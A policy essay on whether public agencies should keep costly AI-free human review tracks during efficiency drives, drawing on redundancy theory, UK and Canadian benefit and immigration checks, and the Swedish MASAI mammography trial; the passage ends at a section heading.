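# Keeping redundant human review alive through public-sector efficiency drives

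## What a redundant human review track is and why it costs money

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, check and sometimes decide cases such as benefit claims, permit applications and fraud referrals. An agency can also set aside some of those cases for an AI-free review track, in which people decide or re-check them without seeing or using the AI's output. The track is redundant in the engineering sense, meaning that it can do a job another part of the system already does. The reviewers draw salaries, and much of the time they reach the decision the AI would have reached at lower cost. That makes them an easy target in an efficiency drive, a government-wide campaign to cut spending or staff while claiming to keep services.

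Rudolf Rojas, IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government. A human in the loop is a person who has to approve an AI system's action, or can stop it, before it takes effect. Rojas said USDA had neither the resources nor the contract support for this after the cutbacks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The department's headcount had fallen from 110,384 to 90,078 by mid-June 2025, according to the inspector general's figures in Clayton (2025), *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed*.

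Rojas did set conditions for using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. He wants them to have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between internal systems and the outside. He also wants continuous monitoring and zero-trust principles, under which a network checks every request, including those from inside. These security conditions limit the damage an agent can do to a network, and monitoring might catch an agent that opens files it shouldn't. They would not reveal that an agent had wrongly refused a farm loan, because a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one on the network.

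Ajay Phogat, senior advisor to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), disagreed at the same event. He favours humans in the loop, considers the security threat from AI real, and compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where whoever hands it over is responsible for the consequences. His argument is about responsibility and doesn't address Rojas's lack of staff. Neither man was announcing his department's policy, and both had security in mind more than casework. Still, Rojas's reasoning easily applies to casework, because an agency that can't afford someone to approve the AI's work will find it even harder to afford someone to repeat it.

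### The three jobs of an AI-free track

An AI-free track can measure how often the AI is wrong, review disputed cases again, and take over the work if the agency withdraws the AI. Each job needs different cases and a different number of people, so a track that does one well may be useless for another.

Two legal scholars, Engstrom and Ho (2020), give the fullest account of using a redundant track for measurement in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, where they call it "prospective benchmarking". When an agency adopts an AI tool, it has people decide a random set of cases without the tool, then compares the results with those of the AI-assisted cases. The Social Security Administration, for instance, could turn off Insight, its software for flagging quality problems in disability decisions, for a random set of claims. Securities investigators could work some cases without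 risk scores.

The random draw matters because groups that choose whether to take part may differ in other ways. Social Security had tried to judge a different reform, which grouped similar cases together, by comparing branches that volunteered for it with branches that refused. Engstrom and Ho point out that this comparison could not separate the effect of the reform from the effect of having keener managers.

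Comparing two random groups shows whether the AI changes average outcomes, such as the share of claims granted. To find the individual cases the AI gets wrong, the agency needs a human answer and an AI answer to the same case. It can get both by running the AI in the background, with its answer hidden from the person deciding the case, or by having a person redo a finished case without seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differ, someone has to work out which was right, and that takes more staff time.

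The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs something close to this. Its model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit, for risk of fraud. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, officials also decide a stratified random sample of requests (one drawn at random within set groups), and the department compares the outcomes with those for requests the model rated high-risk. In 2024–25 the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample. That ratio doesn't give the model's error rate. If 2 in every 100 randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, 6 in every 100 flagged ones would be, and the other 94 would come from honest people. The random sample also includes requests the model would not have flagged, so DWP can use it to look for fraud the model misses.

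Canada's immigration department, IRCC, makes a similar comparison. It routinely checks that its tools' results are consistent with applications that got a full human review, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describe an ongoing check on whether officers reach the same approvals as two tools that approve eligibility in routine work-permit cases. These checks only partly resemble an AI-free track. The two work-permit tools follow rules that staff wrote and use no machine learning. In ordinary processing, officers also receive a spreadsheet showing how the tool sorted each application, and an officer who had it open would not be an independent check.

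Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that benchmarking has weaknesses of its own. Adjudicators who have worked with a tool for years may learn to look only for the problems it flags, so their unaided review misses what the tool misses. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people with long experience from before the tool arrived, but that group shrinks every year. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may also try unusually hard to beat the AI, and reviewers who like it may go easy on it. Working in teams makes either harder to do unnoticed.

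Disputed cases aren't representative of all cases, because people who have lost a benefit complain and people whom the AI has overpaid mostly don't. An agency therefore can't use the share of appeals that succeed to measure the AI's error rate, however carefully it handles the appeals. For disputed cases, the track gives the affected person a fresh decision. US policy requires part of this. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process, and none of the memorandum's minimum practices requires the reviewer to work without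 the AI's output.

Taking over from the AI depends on fallback capacity, the number of cases people could handle if the agency withdrew it. The OMB memorandum can force such a withdrawal, because an agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that fails the minimum practices. The memorandum calls for a fail-safe where practicable but does not specify how many people must be able to carry on the work. In the 2021 text of its directive on automated decisions, the Government of Canada told departments to establish contingency systems or processes, with the details depending on a system's impact level. The work-permit tools were rated level 2, for which IRCC's assessment lists the continuity requirement as "None". IRCC would probably cope without the tools anyway, since its officers still process the complex applications in full and make every final decision, but an agency that had automated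 the whole job would have no staff already doing the work.

Measuring and taking over support each other to a degree. Engstrom and Ho argue that regular human review preserves agency expertise that reliance on AI would otherwise erode. But a track that decides 2,000 of an agency's 100,000 yearly cases maintains only 2 percent of the capacity needed to decide them all, even though it preserves the skill.

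### Why approving AI output is a different job

Many agencies would count an official's sign-off on the AI's proposal as human review. The official may well catch glaring mistakes, but starts from the AI's answer. Engstrom and Ho describe adjudicators with crushing caseloads and high production quotas, who are strongly tempted to ratify the model's prediction quickly. Decisions across the office then become more consistent, which looks like improvement even though officials are no longer really reviewing them. A manager who read the approval rate as an accuracy rate would be mistaking the AI's influence on officials for evidence of its quality.

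Agencies know about this tendency, usually called automation bias, and some try to counter it with training. IRCC teaches officers not to let the sorting results sway them and presents those results in neutral terms. Hiding the result is a stronger measure. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers for one DWP algorithm never see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove, a campaign group, spent three years pressing the department for answers, so it had little reason to make the department look good. Because the score is hidden, these caseworkers can disagree with the algorithm without knowing it, unlike an approver who sees its result.

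The approver is cheaper because the AI has done most of the work by the time the file arrives. A reviewer on the AI-free track has to read the file from the beginning, and when the case is a re-check, the agency pays for it twice. Engstrom and Ho thought the main drawback of their proposal was that some cases would not benefit from the new tool. They called it easy to implement because an agency adopting AI is moving away from a manual process and still has the people who ran it, which is a fair description of the first year. After those people have retired or moved to other work, the agency has to recruit and train reviewers for the same random sample, to do a task that its managers believe it has automated.

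### Redundancy, slack and two meanings of efficiency

Redundancy differs from organizational slack, which is staff, time or money beyond what current output requires. A reviewer who spends all week re-deciding cases is redundant but has no slack, while a district's only inspector may have free afternoons, which are slack, but nobody who could replace her. Budget officials find slack in workload figures and redundancy in organization charts where two units seem to do the same thing. An AI-free track used for measuring needs only redundancy. To take over the AI's work, it also needs slack, or staff whom managers can pull from other duties at short notice.

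The Blavatnik School of Government (2023), introducing a paper by Nigel Ball and Loic Menzies, argues that public services need slack because a service with just enough resources for the essentials has no cover when something goes wrong, whether that is a few absent staff or a national crisis. Ball complains that the UK government, and the Treasury above all, had made efficiency its sole guide to public spending. He says that he and Menzies found a flawed understanding of "waste" behind the problem.

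Some of that disagreement arises because "efficiency" can mean either the lowest cost per case now or the lowest cost once rare failures are included. The same track can be inefficient in the first sense and efficient in the second. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 cases a year with AI at $5 each, or $500,000. Adding a human track for $400,000 a year raises the cost per case to $9, which is wasteful in the first sense. But suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance each year of a serious AI failure, which would cost $20 million without the track and $5 million with it, because reviewers would notice sooner and could keep urgent cases moving. The track then reduces the expected yearly loss from $1 million to $250,000. Including those losses, the expected cost per case is $15 without the track and $11.50 with it.

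The calculation depends on the 1 in 20 and the $20 million, which in practice are guesses, while the $400,000 is a line in this year's budget. The saving arrives in one year out of twenty, probably under a different minister, so an official who cuts the track will most likely see nothing go wrong. As a result, people who defend human review and people who cut it can both sincerely say they are for efficiency.

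### Who controls staffing in a US agency

Three decisions determine whether a US federal agency has reviewers. Congress first passes a law that creates the duty, such as hearing appeals, but often doesn't specify how many people should do it. Congress then appropriates money each year. Under section 3101 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an agency "may employ such number of employees" as Congress appropriates for from year to year, which allows agencies to hire but doesn't by itself require them to. The executive branch makes the third decision through its control of hiring and the pace of spending. The U.S. Code's notes to section 3101 include an executive order to cut 100,000 federal positions and a more recent one on accountability in federal hiring.

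A reviewer's post can therefore disappear while the law still requires the review, leaving an unstaffed mandate.

The executive can undo its own rules more easily than a statute. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the minimum practices for high-impact AI, but the officer must find in writing that compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, went further in a directive that took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group,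 objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. The directive does say that waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact AI. Even so, one official in Phogat's own department can waive the rules on which his preference for humans in the loop depends.

### What stands in for direct evidence

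There is little evidence on review tracks that an agency has expressly labelled AI-free. DWP's control sample and Canada's consistency checks come close, Engstrom and Ho's benchmarking is a proposal, and few laws yet name such a track. Most of the evidence on how these reviewers fare in a round of cuts comes from older kinds of checking. These include second reviews, in which another official looks at a case again, and quality control, in which a unit re-examines a sample of finished work, as well as inspections and internal oversight offices such as inspectors general. Like an AI-free track, they are exposed to cuts because they cost salaries now, while the errors they prevent mostly never become visible.

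The comparison with older checks on human caseworkers is weaker in two places. A single AI model can repeat one mistake across every case it handles, whereas human caseworkers make varied mistakes, so an independent check on AI may be worth more than the older record suggests. An agency could also lose an AI system in a day after a court order or a security breach, but it seldom loses all its caseworkers that quickly, so the older checks are a poor guide to the reviewers' job of taking over when the AI is unavailable.

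## Deciding whether a second, human check is worth paying for

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau applied the engineers' idea of redundancy to government. He was arguing against the belief that duplication and overlap are wasteful, which he later called a "cardinal doctrine in public administration", as Doran recounts in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011). Landau's article begins with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a problem with the rudder.

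The argument for a second check rests on multiplying failure rates. Suppose a check on benefit decisions misses 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 wrong decisions, it lets 100 through. A second check that also misses 10 percent, but for unrelated reasons, catches 90 of those and leaves 10, or 1 percent of the original total. A third would leave one. In Landau's own example, a system fails 1 time in 100, so two such systems fail together 1 time in 10,000, and three 1 time in a million. Each extra check adds to the cost but divides the number of failures. Making one check nearly perfect usually costs far more, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post that applies Landau to weapons buying.

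That multiplication justifies a reviewer's salary only if the second check fails on different cases from the first. The office also needs a sensible rule for what to do when the two checks disagree, and somebody with time to act on what the reviewers find. The errors the reviewers prevent must cost more than the reviewers do.

### Whether the two checks fail on different cases

On June 24, 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 that could fly on one engine lost all four over the Indian Ocean when a cloud of volcanic ash clogged them. The aviation industry had considered the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted when the plane sank out of the cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses this incident alongside the loss of Ariane 5, a European rocket, in 1996.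 The rocket's guidance computer shut down after its software produced a number too big to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which hit the same problem and shut down milliseconds later.

A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, gives the general rule that no amount of redundancy can bring the failure rate below the rate of failures that have a common cause. Suppose each check in the benefits example still misses 10 percent of wrong decisions, but 4 of those 10 percentage points come from forged documents that would fool any reader. Two checks together then miss about 4.4 percent, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. A third check lowers the figure only to about 4.0 percent, so it's hardly worth paying for.

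The second check in that example still more than halves the misses. As Doran notes, Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's who studied public transport agencies in US cities, argued in *Parallel Systems* (1985) that redundant systems don't have to be completely independent to make the whole more reliable. In a passage Farnam Street quotes, he illustrated full independence with a car whose two brake circuits each fail 1 time in 10 and so fail together 1 time in 100. Public agencies are seldom that independent, since they share laws, budgets and often computer systems, so Bendor's argument about partial independence matters more to them than the brake example.

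The legal scholars Nancy Staudt and David Weisbach separately applied Landau's reasoning to poverty relief. A family that the food-stamp program misses may still get help through the earned income tax credit, which a different department runs. Both scholars cautioned that the value of this overlap depends on the two departments failing independently.

A reviewer who works without AI tends to make different kinds of mistake from an AI, but both rely on the same file, so a missing medical report can mislead them both. A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer will share more of its errors. To judge whether the reviewer is worth the money, an agency needs to know what share of the AI's mistakes the reviewer catches, which the reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show. A second copy of the same AI might have very high overall accuracy and catch none of the first copy's mistakes. Ariane 5's backup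 computer, for example, ran the same software as the primary and failed in the same way.

### What to do when the two disagree

Landau's multiplication counts only the errors that get through. Reviewers also raise false alarms, and a second reviewer can add to them. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error and used it to study NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger. NASA can launch when it is unsafe or delay a safe launch, just as a benefits office can wrongly approve or refuse a claim.

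Suppose two reviewers each wrongly approve 10 percent of bad claims and wrongly refuse 10 percent of good ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve a claim, only 1 percent of bad claims succeed, because both reviewers have to err. But 19 percent of good claims are wrongly refused, because the first reviewer refuses 10 percent and the second refuses 10 percent of the remaining 90 percent. If approval from either reviewer is enough, wrongful approvals rise to 19 percent and wrongful refusals fall to 1 percent.

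The table applies these rates to 10,000 claims, of which 9,000 deserve approval. It also includes a rule under which a third reviewer settles disagreements. The last column counts only reviews that could change the outcome. When both reviewers must approve, for instance, the second can skip any claim the first has refused.

| Rule | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Total errors | Extra reviews |
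|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 10 | 1,710 | 1,720 | 8,200 |
| Either may approve | 190 | 90 | 280 | 1,800 |
| A third settles disagreements | 28 | 252 | 280 | 11,800 |

Here the office that requires two approvals pays for 8,200 extra reviews and ends up with more errors than it started with, nearly all of them refusals of valid claims. Sending only the refusals to a second reviewer costs less than a quarter as much and removes most of the errors, leaving 280. The third-reviewer rule also leaves 280 errors, with far fewer wrongful approvals among them, but it needs more than six times as many extra reviews as checking only the refusals.

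These results depend on most of the claims being good and on the two kinds of error mattering equally. If the applications were for permits to store explosives, an agency might willingly refuse 1,710 safe applicants to avoid approving more than 10 dangerous ones. An official who defends reviewers as "a second pair of eyes" should therefore be able to say which rule they work under, because the same reviewers can protect either the budget or the claimants, depending on the rule.

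Whoever settles disagreements between the AI and the human reviewers can also fail. Downer explains that engineers need a mechanism to decide which of two redundant parts has gone wrong, and that duplicating this mechanism would require another to oversee the duplicates. In an office, a senior official usually makes that decision. If the official always sides with the AI, the second check changes nothing, however many faults the reviewers find.

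### Having people free to respond

When a reviewer discovers a fault in the AI, other people have to switch it off or correct it, reopen the affected cases and decide new ones by hand in the meantime. This requires organizational slack, which Richard Cyert and James March described in 1963 as resources beyond "total necessary payments". L. J. Bourgeois wrote in 1981 that slack stops a "tightly wound organization" from rupturing when activity surges. If an outage puts an office one day's work behind, staff with 5 percent of their time free need 20 working days to catch up, while staff with no free time never do unless demand falls or they work longer hours.

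Both phrases appear in *Ready, willing, and able?* (Elston and Zhang, 2025), which tested what slack does in government. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether UK public bodies spend money well, made 1,674 recommendations between 2010 and 2015. Elston and Zhang analysed the 1,430 that went to 49 ministries and agencies. They recorded whether each body agreed, how precise a completion date it gave, and when it reported the work finished, following progress until November 2020.

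They measured slack in four ways: how much of its administration budget a body left unspent, whether that budget had grown, what share of staff were managers, and how many staff said in an annual survey that their workload and work-life balance were acceptable. Their models allowed for lasting differences between organizations and for events that affected all of them in a given year. For most measures they used the previous year's slack, because a ministry's response could not have caused slack that came before it.

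Bodies with growing administration budgets had an estimated 80 percent chance of accepting a request, against 68 percent for those with flat or shrinking ones. The difference was larger for staff contentment with workload and work-life balance, as measured by the staff survey. The estimated chance was 39 percent where 45.5 percent of staff were content, and 95 percent where 75 percent were. Bodies with growing budgets were also 1.37 times as likely to finish an outstanding task at any given moment. Total headcount predicted little, and having more managers didn't help.

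The result for unspent budgets is harder to use. Moving from the middle to the top of Elston and Zhang's scale raised the estimated chance of acceptance from 70 to 96 percent, but that meant raising the underspend from 0.6 to 71.1 percent, which no finance ministry would tolerate for long. An underspend can also come from unfilled posts, which leave a body with spare money but no one to do the work. The bodies reported their own completion dates, and the study measured how fast they made changes but not how well. Elston and Zhang accept that the staff survey may partly reflect morale.

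The study supports one part of the argument for an AI-free track, which is that a department with spare capacity is more likely to fix a fault after somebody has pointed it out. It doesn't show whether a second reviewer would find the fault, and a department could have plenty of spare capacity without any independent check on its AI.

More slack isn't always better, either. In a 1996 study of departments in two multinational companies, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati reported that innovation rose with slack up to a point and fell beyond it. They reasoned that spare resources encourage experiments but weaken the discipline that ends bad ones. Corporate innovation is very different from checking benefit claims, so an agency can't use this finding to decide how much slack to keep, but it is evidence against treating every cut as a loss.

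### The case for cutting the second check

Some slack is waste. The economist Harvey Leibenstein called the loss from running an organization below its best "X-inefficiency". Elston and Zhang class it as slack that everyday operations have absorbed, which managers can recover only through reform. A budget official looking at workload figures will struggle to tell an office that holds people in reserve from one that works slowly, and the slow office's managers have an incentive to claim that they are holding people in reserve.

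William Niskanen gave a more general reason to distrust what agencies say about their own needs. In his 1971 model, an agency knows what its services cost and the legislature doesn't. The agency asks for the largest budget the legislature will grant and supplies more than the public would want at that price. If he is right, a review unit's director who testifies that it needs 40 reviewers has a reason to overstate the number. Gary Miller and Terry Moe later changed the assumptions about who held the information and the power, and found that agencies could also supply too little. Niskanen favoured competition between agencies, which requires some duplication. Doran points out that Niskanen also borrowed a version of Landau's argument, that competing agencies would use different methods and so insure against the catastrophic failure of any one of them.

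Much of the duplication in government was never meant to catch errors. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 82 programs to ensure teacher quality. Doran traces such duplication to congressional committees with overlapping territories, each of which creates its own programs and has the procedural power to protect them. Teacher-training grants from different committees aren't checks on each other. A reformer who suspects waste in those 82 programs has good grounds, and Landau's arithmetic doesn't count against this suspicion, because it applies only where one unit can catch or make up for another's failure. On an organization chart, an AI-free track can look like more of the same duplication.

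Even a second review that an agency designed as a check may not work as one, because people change their behaviour when they know somebody else is doing the same job. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled agents who choose how much effort to make and found that several can be less effective than one, since each can leave the work to the others. In his model, redundancy improved reliability only when each agent had a moderate chance of success and effort was not much of a burden. The check in the earlier example misses 10 percent of wrong decisions. If two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and each now misses 35 percent, together they miss about 12 percent, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss.

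An agency can reduce this temptation by hiding from reviewers whether anyone else will see the file, or by making their decision the one that takes effect. Reviewers have that authority in a track that decides a random set of cases outright, but not in one that re-checks finished files.

Ting also found that redundancy helps most when the agents' goals differ from those of the politician in charge, and that a politician who can close an agency that performs badly may not need redundancy. The nearest equivalent for AI is the power to cancel the supplier's contract. That gives the supplier a reason to do well, but only if the agency can tell when the AI is doing badly.

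Added safeguards can create dangers of their own. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He described three ways it could backfire: common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once; shirking; and overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take bigger risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three. According to Downer, Sagan had earlier found that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly set off nuclear wars.

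Overcompensation is a particular risk with a small review track. Managers who know that "humans check the AI" may give the AI harder cases, even though humans review only 2 in 100. But Sagan's argument doesn't show that fewer guards are better. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that it proves only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that adding guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Bunn noted that Sagan acknowledged this.

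Duplication can also burden people outside the agency. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) linked bureaucratic redundancy to higher compliance costs for contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships. An AI-free re-check needn't burden claimants if the reviewer uses the papers already on file, but it will if claimants must always submit the same documents again or wait for the re-check to finish before they are paid.

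### If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

The objections so far would apply to any second check, but a newer one is specific to AI. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, the person seems to add only cost and error. AI plausibly does make fewer mistakes in a growing range of casework, so a defence of human review that depends on people being better than AI won't last.

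As an invented example, suppose an AI is wrong in 2 percent of yes-or-no decisions and a reviewer is wrong in 10 percent, independently. Over 10,000 cases, the AI makes 200 errors. If the reviewer re-decides every case and the reviewer's decision is always final, there will be 1,000 errors, so the objection to that arrangement is correct.

The agency could instead have a senior official look again at every case where the AI and the reviewer disagree. There would be 1,160 of these, with the AI wrong in 180 and the reviewer wrong in 980. If the official gets 95 percent of them right, 58 errors remain, along with 20 in cases where the AI and the reviewer made the same mistake. That leaves 78 errors instead of 200, so a less accurate checker has improved the results of a more accurate one. But preventing those 122 errors took 10,000 reviews and 1,160 second looks, or about 91 pieces of human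 work for each error, which few agencies could defend for every routine case.

The better reason to keep some reviewers is that the AI's 2 percent average describes its past performance on a particular set of cases, under the rules of the time. Since then the legislature may have changed the law, the supplier may have updated the model, or fraudsters may have learned what the AI accepts. Many systems send people the cases in which the AI's confidence is low, which is sensible but works only for faults that lower the confidence score. If the AI misreads a new form with high confidence, nobody receives those cases and the performance dashboard looks normal.

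Reviewers can reveal such a fault even when they are less accurate than the AI. If they re-decide 500 randomly chosen cases a month without seeing the AI's answers, they will disagree with it in about 58 at the error rates above. If an update then raises the AI's error rate from 2 to 12 percent, they will disagree in about 98, and chance alone would seldom move the count by more than 15. The count rises because the AI's error rate has changed while the reviewers' has stayed at 10 percent. A sample of this size would probably miss a fault that affected only 1 claimant in 200, because it would include just two or three affected cases.

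Acquisition Talk describes the same effect in rocketry. The US Department of Defense was paying more than $400 million per launch on average and had no second supplier to compare the first one with. It learned that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost under $100 million only after SpaceX built a rival rocket.

Believing that the AI is superior can make its failures harder to notice. The aviation industry thought four engines could not fail together, and it trained pilots to doubt the instruments that would have shown such a failure. An agency that is sure of its AI may blame poor reviewers for a sudden rise in disagreements between reviewers and the AI. It is safer to decide in advance how large a rise will trigger an investigation.

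The objection also depends on a measured error rate. To know that an AI errs 2 percent of the time, an agency needs correct answers from another source. Sometimes these arrive later, as when an employer's tax filing confirms or contradicts the income a claimant declared. No later record settles whether a person is too ill to work, so for judgements like this the agency has to ask people who haven't seen the AI's decision. If the agency abolished the human track because the AI had tested well, it would no longer be able to repeat the test for these judgements.

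A second AI might do the checking more cheaply, so the agency could afford to run it on every case. If a different supplier built it from different data, it could also catch many of the first AI's errors. But two models that learned from the same past decisions may miss the same errors, and a court order against automated decisions would stop both. To test for overlap in what they miss, the agency can give the second AI and the human reviewers cases the first AI is known to have got wrong, then compare how many errors each catches and at what price. If the second AI does much better, human review loses much of its value for routine measurement. The agency would then have to justify human review by the disputed cases reviewers hear and the fallback capacity it preserves.

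### When the second check is waste

Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, classify military duplication by whether the units differ from each other and whether commanders use everything the units produce or only the best of it. Extra armoured divisions are alike and all of them fight, so they add capacity. American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles are different means of delivering the same nuclear retaliation, and any one would be enough. A human re-check done without AI resembles the nuclear forces more than the divisions, because two different methods produce one usable decision.

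That comparison suggests where the agency is wasting money. If reviewers look up the AI's answer before writing their own, or for any other reason catch few of its mistakes, the agency is paying for two checks but getting little more than one. If nobody settles disagreements, or the AI's answer always prevails, the agency is paying for a second opinion it doesn't use. It may be able to fix the first problem by hiding the AI's output from reviewers, and the second by giving someone authority to settle disagreements, without ending the human review.

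A check can work as intended and still cost too much. At $20 per review, the arrangement that took 91 reviews to prevent one error would cost about $1,800 per error prevented. That is too much if the typical error is a $50 overcharge that the agency refunds on request, but worth paying if it is a disability pension wrongly stopped for a year. A second check also adds little if the same errors would be discovered within days anyway, as when a bank rejects a payment to a mistyped account number.

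Reserves can decay without anyone noticing. Downer describes the rudder control of the Boeing 737, which had a main slide and a reserve. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration criticised the design because the reserve slide moved so rarely that it could fail unnoticed, leaving the aircraft one fault away from disaster. Similarly, officials who are listed as emergency caseworkers but haven't decided a case for three years may no longer be able to do the work, in which case the agency is paying for fallback capacity it no longer has.

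Duplication can also survive because someone profits from it. Blanken and Lepore cite the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, two 1950s missiles that one general compared to a Ford and a Chevrolet. They also quote Charles Krulak, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, who took four years to overcome resistance from industry and its political allies and get rid of an anti-aircraft missile he didn't want. A review unit can acquire similar defenders. Their support is poor evidence that the unit works, though their interest in it doesn't make it useless.

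A review track that has found almost nothing for years is the hardest to judge. Its reviewers may be checking an AI that rarely fails, or they may have stopped looking. A manager can find out which by slipping files with known errors into their work. If the reviewers catch the errors, their record is evidence that the AI rarely fails, and the agency can reasonably ask whether a smaller sample would be enough. If they miss them, the agency is paying for a second check it isn't getting.

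## Testing whether a human reviewer can safely be removed

The best evidence on removing a reviewer comes from breast screening. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), which strains the limited supply of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. That is about 2,300 extra readings for each extra cancer, so an official looking for savings would soon consider cutting the second reader. The additional cancers found are a reason not to do so without evidence that it is safe.

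### The Swedish screening trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to have their scans read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total, still went to two radiologists, and nearly all the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score and, on riskier scans, marks around suspicious areas. The researchers asked them to read the scan before switching on the marks. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

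For most women, the trial therefore compared one radiologist with AI to two without it. It doesn't show that the second radiologist added nothing before AI, or what a second radiologist would add once the first has AI.

Lång and colleagues describe two limits the team set in advance. The team could halt the trial if radiologists in the AI group found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing program. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the figures were 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without, so the trial continued. The limit was loose, since detection could have dropped by more than a third without reaching it. By the time of the check, about 40,000 women had already had AI-supported screening. For an earlier warning, the team monitored the share of women called back for more tests, because a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

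The other limit concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some grew after the scan, but others were visible on it and the radiologists missed them. The team decided that AI-supported screening would pass if it led to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than double reading. Statisticians call this limit a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that a trial's team will accept in return for some other benefit.

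*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. The table combines both sets of results.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
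|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. At 50 readings an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, this saved roughly 970 hours of a radiologist's time.

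ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancer result as a 12 percent reduction. But Gommers and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio between the groups, so the data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. An expert panel called the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. AI-supported screening passed narrowly on the measure that mattered most, because the upper limit of 18 percent was below the 20 percent increase allowed. However, the higher detection at screening makes a real increase in missed cancers less likely.

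Whether 20 percent was the right margin is a value judgement. At the Swedish rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the margin allows about 0.35 more per 1,000. A country that screens 2.1 million women a year, as the UK does, could therefore have about 740 more interval cancers a year and still be within the margin. Reasonable people could accept that increase to save radiologists' time, or refuse it, but they should decide before they know the result.

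The MASAI trial doesn't justify removing the remaining radiologist, even where the risk looks tiny. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 scans that the AI scored from 1 to 7. Leaving those scans to the AI would have saved about two-thirds of the AI group's remaining readings, but missed at least those six cancers. This change would need its own trial, because a person read every scan in MASAI, but an efficiency drive could easily present it as the obvious next step.

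### What screening programs did with the result

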